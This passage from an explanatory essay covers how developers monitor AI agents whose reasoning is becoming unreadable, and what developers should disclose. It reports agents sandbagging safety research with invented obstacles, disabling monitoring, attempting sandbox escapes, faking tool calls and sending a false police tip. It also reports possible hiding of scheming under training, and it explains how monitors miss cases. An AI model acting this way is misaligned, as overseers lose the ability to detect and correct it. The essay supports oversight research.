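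OpenAI's later stages are a sensible answer to this part of the problem. Suppose an investigating agent dismisses 99% of the false alarms and 10% of the real cases. About 18 of the original 1,009 alerts would remain, of which about eight would be real on average. A small team could read all 18. But if the reviewer had caught only four real cases, the investigator could pass on at most four, however well it worked, because it would never receive the six that the reviewer missed.

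### When monitors miss the same cases

To catch more misbehaviour, a developer can run several monitors on the same traffic and investigate anything that any of them flags. Suppose a text monitor misses 20% of cases and a probe misses 30%. If their errors are independent, the probe misses 30% of the cases that the text monitor missed, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. If the probe misses every case that the text monitor misses, together they still miss 20%, the same as the text monitor alone.

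The general rule is:

P(both miss) = P(text monitor misses) × P(probe misses, given that the text monitor missed)

The calculation becomes less favourable when the reasoning is unreadable. Suppose the text monitor now misses 60% of cases while the probe still misses 30%:

| | Missed by both if errors are independent | Missed by both if errors overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Text monitor misses 20% | 6% | 20% |
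| Text monitor misses 60% | 18% | 30% |

If the monitors' errors are independent, the developer could get back to missing 6% of cases by adding a third independent monitor that misses no more than a third of them, which may be achievable. If their errors overlap completely, the new monitor would have to miss no more than 6% by itself, and a developer who had such a monitor would hardly need the other two. Extra monitors can also add false alarms. If two monitors each wrongly flag 0.1% of the million transcripts and flag different ones, people have to review about 2,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

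Real errors will probably fall between these extremes. They are likely to overlap mainly because monitors often need the same missing evidence. If an agent never writes down why it chose a weak experiment, ten text monitors can all read the transcript and find nothing wrong. Monitors built on the same model and given similar instructions are also likely to share blind spots. monika_j and Hobbhahn note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

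Other causes can weaken several monitors at once. As Help Net Security explains, a new model may behave differently from the one its monitors were designed for, and they still apply the old standard until somebody updates them. Human review may not be independent either. When an agent submits code with its own explanation, the reviewer tends to accept the stated intent. Over time, the tests an agent writes can also come to miss the same problems the agent does, and reviewers then use those tests to check later work.

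Adding a monitor that uses a different kind of evidence is therefore more valuable than adding another copy of the same reviewer. The faked tool calls in the Hugging Face incident could fool any monitor that reads only the transcript, but comparing the transcript with network logs could reveal a connection missing from the transcript. Probes may also catch cases that text monitors miss, but a probe could learn to miss the same cases if researchers label its training examples using what models wrote in their reasoning.

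OpenAI's system gets only part of the benefit of combining monitors, because it mostly uses them one after another. Using the same invented figures, suppose a probe that misses 30% of cases filters what goes to a reviewer that misses 20%. The probe passes on 70% of the real cases, and the random sample adds 5% of the other 30%, or 1.5 percentage points. The reviewer then catches 80% of that 71.5%, which is about 57% of all cases. If both monitors examined everything and either could raise an alert, they would catch 94%. OpenAI presumably tunes its probes to flag so much because most of the cases they miss never reach the reviewer. Skipping the probes removes that risk for Codex traffic and frontier training, but then no probe can catch what the reviewer misses there.

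### What a fall in alerts would show

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a leading AI company that suspects its most capable model of misalignment and can't read the model's reasoning. In one version of the story, the company keeps using the model under extra monitoring. A real company could face the same decision, though the scenario is not evidence of what will happen.

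A fall in the number of alerts, even after correcting for false alarms, doesn't show whether the model is misbehaving less or the monitors are missing more. Suppose the model misbehaved 100 times in one month, and monitors with 90% recall caught 90 cases. If they catch 40 the next month, the model might have misbehaved only about 44 times with recall unchanged, or 100 times again with recall down to 40%.

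OpenAI and Apollo Research ran into a milder version of this problem when they trained models not to scheme. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that o3's rate of covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information) fell from 13% to 0.4%. But such training might remove scheming or teach a model to hide it better, and OpenAI acknowledges that both look the same from outside.

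The researchers edited the models' chains of thought and found that covert behaviour increased when they removed reasoning about being tested and decreased when they added it. The improvement may therefore have come partly from models recognising the tests. With a model that reasons in vectors, researchers would have to find the representation of being tested before they could change it. They have done this with some text-based models, but it is much harder than editing a sentence.

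thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI report that the model added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. In most of these sessions, the model's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

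Researchers noticed the problem in their own work, then tested for it with coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as improving a model's abilities. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. Sol had not shown the same problem.

Astra's underperformance is not good evidence of a secret plan to undermine safety research. Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that it was strategic. He suggests a simpler explanation, that Astra found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly. Whatever the motive, the case is worrying for monitoring because a single poor piece of work looked like an ordinary failure, and only a comparison across many tasks revealed the pattern. Williams also warns that misalignment may become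 harder to detect as developers remove its more visible forms.

OpenAI tries not to teach models to hide misbehaviour from its monitors. When a monitor flags a training sample, the company keeps the sample in training and leaves the model's reward unchanged, so the model gains nothing by avoiding the flag. This addresses the most direct pressure to hide, but developers could still create some indirectly. OpenAI tracks flags during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or stop a run. If a developer repeatedly kept the runs with the fewest flags, it could end up favouring models whose misbehaviour its monitors fail to recognise.

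The best way to interpret a fall in alerts is to measure recall separately. A developer could regularly add known cases of misbehaviour to the monitored traffic without telling the reviewers which they were. If the monitors kept catching 90% of these while real alerts fell by half, better conduct would be the more likely explanation, but if they caught only 40%, the fall would be weak evidence of better conduct. The cases would need to come from the current model, since an older model's transcripts might contain much more revealing reasoning.

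Even this method is limited, because developers can plant only misbehaviour they know how to produce. A monitor could catch every planted sandbox escape and still miss a subtle bias in research. An agent told to misbehave may also leave different evidence from one that chooses to. Controlled comparisons such as the one with Astra can help with this, but researchers first need some idea of which difference to look for.

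### Monitoring without readable reasoning

Extra monitoring is still valuable when nobody can read a model's reasoning. It can catch visible acts, such as opening a forbidden connection or deleting a security check. A monitor can stop an agent from copying a password file even if the agent's motive is unknown. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server or escape a sandbox, monitors with access to its actions caught it every time.

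Better monitoring can also speed up the response. In OpenAI's replay, the warning came more than 30 hours before the most serious harm, which would have left time to shut the agents down even if nobody understood their aims. The benefit is smaller when an agent can do the damage in one step. According to Help Net Security, a warning about an agent's code may arrive only after the company has added it to its software. Blocking dangerous actions would help more in such cases.

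Containment can give monitors more time. An agent that has to get past several barriers will probably take more visible steps, which gives monitors more chances to detect it. OpenAI now considers training frontier models without live internet access the responsible approach, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the system. It also says it does not want to rely on any single safeguard.

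Records are also useful after an incident. Network logs can show where data went, and an investigating agent can reconstruct the order of events from the files and commands. This may be enough to repair the damage, close the security gap and build a better monitor, but it may not be enough to tell a misunderstanding from a deliberate attack. In both October cases, OpenAI could see that the agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring, and had then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. If the agents had reasoned in vectors, investigators would still have found the disabled alerts and the missing monitor, but probably not that explanation.

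The most important thing that extra monitoring can't provide is a good reason to infer from silence that a model's aims are harmless. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful goal, and that monitors would by now have had a 90% chance of catching a model with such a goal. If they have found nothing, and false alarms are ignored for simplicity, the chance that the model has the goal falls to:

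(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If the monitors would have had only a 40% chance of catching it, the result is about 6.3%. If that chance was only 5% by now, because the model would probably have waited for a better opportunity, the result is 9.5%. In that case, the developer has learned almost nothing from the lack of alerts, and monitoring ten times as much ordinary traffic might not help, because the model would have done nothing wrong in it.

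Readable reasoning could improve these odds by revealing a goal before the model acts on it. Probes might eventually do the same, but the evidence that they can detect lasting goals is weak, and almost nobody has tested them on misaligned models that reason in vectors.

In its system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI calls the model's underlying alignment the main way to avoid harm in large-scale external use and describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection. OpenAI also warns that similar declines in future models would probably soon leave it much less confident in detecting many kinds of misalignment. According to Diario TI, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in October 2026 and concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. That reason will weaken as models become more capable.

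## Whether developers should keep reasoning readable

Extra monitoring can't fully make up for unreadable reasoning, so developers have to decide whether to keep a model's reasoning readable even when another design would be cheaper or more capable.

### The case for a design requirement

In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability and publish the results, methods and limitations in their system cards. They also asked developers to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Jakub Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt, who later disagreed about Astra, both signed the paper.

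The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, gave more specific advice on architecture in its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026). The brief recommends designs that need a written chain of thought for long sequential reasoning, at least until methods for reading activations give similar insight. It also advises developers not to train the chain of thought to look nice, and to consider monitorability scores when choosing algorithms, data and architecture. For example, a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

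The Forum's advice on training and architecture applies only "all else equal", and it accepts that other considerations may override the advice. Its example is process supervision, which rewards a model for good reasoning steps as well as good answers. This might make models safer, but it puts training pressure on the text that monitors read. The Forum gives no figure for how much capability a company should give up, so a company could follow the advice and still choose a less readable design if the gain seemed large enough.

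Developers have good reasons to decide early whether to keep reasoning readable. Alex Mallen, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, expects that once agents communicate in vectors, companies would find it very costly to return to natural language. Greenblatt says his team relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that latent reasoning would have greatly undermined the investigation. Text is also easier for non-specialists to understand. An executive can read a sentence in which an agent plans a break-in, but would need an expert to interpret a probe's score. That could matter when someone has to persuade a company to withdraw a profitable model.

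Competition makes readability harder to preserve. A company that adopts a cheaper but less readable design keeps the savings, while the public shares the risk. Even a company that wants to preserve readability may hesitate to pay for it if its competitors won't.

OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. They had been pushing inside the company for industry-wide commitments, and the newsletter Understanding AI reports that they think the dismissals were related to this work. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In a joint letter, the three asked frontier companies not to make changes that further reduce monitorability while the companies rely on it for safety.

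Competition may also encourage developers to keep reasoning readable. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon, because the same amount of misalignment is more dangerous in a more capable model. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid agents they can't trust. But this incentive works only if they notice misbehaviour, which is less likely when monitoring gets worse.

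### What readability costs

Looping can make a model cheaper to run. In an example from Understanding AI, a model that runs its 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model while needing less memory.

However, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out, running more layers for each token uses computation that could produce more tokens instead. Suppose a customer's budget covers 120,000 layer passes. An ordinary model with 120 layers could produce 1,000 tokens, while the same model looped twice could produce only 500. The looped model is better only if each token improves enough to make up for the smaller number. This gives developers a reason to limit looping, but one who wanted only the best performance at a given price might still choose the looped model, which would leave a monitor with half as much text.

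Written reasoning has never been a complete record of how a model reaches its answer. Models often fail to mention hints that changed their answers, and some have left out the influence of a patient's sex on a diagnosis. A rule that only required models to write in English could therefore reward a company for fluent text that gave a monitor little information. A better rule would require evidence that monitors can detect misbehaviour, and treat readable text as one way to make that possible.

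### Whether fragility is a reason to give up

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI opposes making legible reasoning a principle. He thinks the effort to protect it has been worthwhile so far, but that any strategy that depends on it will eventually fail. He also thinks coordinating the industry around such a brittle technique is a bad strategy.

Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early, while nobody has a long-term replacement. He also rejected the claim that the technique is fundamentally unsound, pointing to research on measuring how far developers can rely on it.

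Even if Achiam is right about the future, that is not a reason to abandon readable reasoning now. If it stops being useful in two years, abandoning it today would give up two years of warnings, while relying on it alone would leave developers with no alternative when it failed. Achiam's more persuasive point is that coordination has a downside, because a company that met an industry standard for readability might feel safe and put too little effort into alternatives.

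Giving up readable reasoning would make alternatives harder to develop, because researchers use readable reasoning to label examples for probes and to check translations of activations. While the text is still informative, they can run a new tool and a text monitor on the same transcripts and see what each one misses. This is a strong reason to develop alternatives before giving up readable reasoning.

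Researchers disagree about how soon monitoring based on a model's internals could match chain-of-thought monitoring. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicts that it will do at least as well within a year. Greenblatt doubts that strong methods will exist by then. He adds that activation-based methods could overtake chain-of-thought monitors simply because those monitors had lost nearly all their value. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, calls the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability.

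The evidence so far favours Greenblatt and Nanda, since probes are still unreliable at detecting lasting goals and researchers have barely tested them on misaligned models that reason in vectors. A developer should therefore compare any replacement for text monitors with how well those monitors work on models that still write informative reasoning. Otherwise, the replacement could seem better only because the text had deteriorated.

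### What developers could disclose

Korbak says that most policies for preserving monitorability involve complex trade-offs, but he sees no significant downside to measuring it and using the results in decisions about training and deployment. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose what developers should report. They identify five conditions that have to hold for monitoring to work, and an indicator for each:

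| Condition | How it can fail | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a chain of thought and needs it for complex reasoning | The reasoning moves into vectors | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read the text | The language drifts or becomes compressed | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| The text reflects the model's computation | The model justifies an answer it had already reached, computes something the text doesn't reflect, or hides information in its wording | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
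| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is weak, colludes with the model, or fails to see through its evasion | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor |
| Reading the text improves on watching actions alone | The text becomes too poor to help, or action-only monitoring catches up | Results for action-only, CoT-only and full-context monitors |

Outside access to the text comes first because nobody can check the other results without it. METR has already received raw chains of thought from companies in a pilot assessment. But companies have reason to be cautious, since competitors could train models on the text, and it can contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. This is compatible with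 the advice of the Forum, which does not recommend that companies publish chains of thought, because public attention could create pressure to sanitise them.

The developer would calibrate a grading model against human ratings, then use it to score legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Some reasoning is already hard to read. When OpenAI reported on agents that had disabled its monitoring, it published plain-language interpretations beside some of the agents' original reasoning.

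Researchers need several tests of faithfulness because reasoning can be unfaithful in different ways. Hint tests may expose a justification the model wrote after the fact. Researchers can also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes as expected, or paraphrase it without changing its apparent meaning. If performance drops after paraphrasing, the exact wording may have carried hidden information.

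To report detection, the developer would test a monitor on standard scenarios and describe any important differences between that monitor and the one it runs on real traffic. This would help prevent a developer from publishing results for a specialised monitor that it never uses in practice.

If a company publishes only the difference between two monitors' catch rates, readers can easily misinterpret the value of reading the chain of thought. Suppose the action-only monitor catches 60% of cases and the full-context monitor catches 80%. The 20-point gap could shrink to 5 points because the action-only monitor improved to 75%, or because the full-context monitor fell to 65%. The developer would be catching less only in the second case. The gap can also become negative, as in the simulation where a monitor missed more violations by GPT-6 Astra when it could read the chain of thought. Davies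 and Bearman ask developers to include a scenario with biased reasoning, which could reveal this problem.

Their five indicators omit the length of the reasoning, which would be useful to report. In their scoring of 21 possible disclosures, legibility tied with a measure of how much the text covers, and they chose legibility because it measures readability more directly. But most of Astra's decline in ordinary monitoring tests happened because it wrote less. A model could keep a perfect legibility score while its reasoning shrank to a few clear sentences. The detection results might reveal the decline, but a developer would also need the length to explain it.

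Davies and Bearman also audited public disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. They gave all three companies full marks for reporting how much the chain of thought helps monitors, and partial marks for everything else. The companies use different tests and definitions, so their results are hard to compare. Google DeepMind, for example, says its Gemini 4 Argon model is harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning is still legible and informative. This doesn't show whether Argon is easier or harder to monitor than Astra.

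Reporting a decline in readability doesn't prevent it. OpenAI's disclosures about Astra attracted considerable criticism, but the company still released the model. Voluntary reporting can also put the most candid company at a disadvantage, since a competitor that publishes less gives critics less to criticize. Common reporting requirements would reduce this problem.

### Reporting depth before training

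Tests of monitorability usually require a trained model, and by then the company has spent most of the money. But a company can calculate opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between readable steps, before training begins. Greenblatt and two colleagues at Redwood Research propose that companies report this figure and have outsiders verify it.

Under the proposal, companies would also share evidence, reviewed by third parties, on how different architectures and training methods affect monitorability. They would publish a policy stating which architectures could reduce monitorability, what evidence would rule this out, and how they would weigh monitorability against better performance.

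A single depth figure could still give false reassurance if a company can easily change the number of loops. The model in the earlier example had a depth of 18,600 when it ran its layers twice. If it also worked well with eight loops, the company could raise its depth to 74,400 without building a new model. Redwood Research considers the maximum depth used in practice most important, but also sees value in reporting the maximum depth at which the model performs well. The second figure would help answer Greenblatt's question about whether OpenAI could easily add loops to Astra.

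Redwood Research also suggests that companies disclose whether they train low-depth models on the outputs of high-depth ones, because the low-depth models might inherit some of the dangers. Its depth measure might not reflect how much harder deeply recurrent models would become to monitor if they switched from communicating in text to exchanging vectors. Depth is therefore most useful as an early warning that a company should test further.

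### Accountability after an incident

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that companies should not give up the ability to scrutinise their systems in order to make them more capable. They point to a series of incidents in 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

A record of the agent's actions would show that it sent the false tip, but not whether it believed the tip, misunderstood a test or meant to mislead the police. Readable reasoning could help investigators tell which, and the law often treats honest mistakes, carelessness and deliberate harm differently. The agent's intent might not settle the company's liability, but reasoning records could also help establish whether the company had missed earlier warnings. If several past agents had written about sending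 false reports, the company would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the incident.

Accountability depends more on readable reasoning under some legal rules than under others. If a company had to pay for any damage its agents caused, a victim would mainly need to prove that an agent caused it. If the victim also had to prove negligence, evidence of what the company could have known would matter much more. A court would still have to treat the agent's chain of thought with caution, since it can be incomplete or false.

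### Binding rules and company promises

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must submit a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time they put a model on the market. According to TNW, the report must cover evaluations, safety measures and any reports from external evaluators, and include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. OpenAI has signed the full Code. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

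This reporting duty could give regulators useful evidence about monitorability, but it isn't a duty to keep reasoning readable. A model that reasoned in vectors would still have inputs and outputs to sample. The other commitments deal with readable reasoning more directly but have less force:

| Commitment | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | Evaluations, safety measures and samples | Required of companies that sign the Code |
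| Frontier Model Forum's brief | Architecture, training and monitorability tests | Industry recommendation |
| OpenAI's Astra system card | No further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment | Company promise |
| Google DeepMind's Argon report | Possible outside access to raw chains of thought | At the company's discretion |
| Anthropic's policy on evaluators | Sharing architectural information when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment | Stated intention |

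OpenAI's promise is the most relevant to future models, but the company hasn't specified the limit. This is a serious gap because, in its November study, OpenAI calls monitorability a "core pillar" of its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. A useful limit would name the tests, the lowest acceptable results and what OpenAI would do if a model fell below them. For example, OpenAI could commit to delaying deployment until another method caught the cases its monitors had begun to miss.

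Pachocki wants commitments like these to become widely mandated safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Dean Ball, who also works at OpenAI, wants legislation that would let independent experts examine architectural decisions and report to governments and the public. Under the current promise, OpenAI can set the limit itself and decide whether its next model has crossed it.
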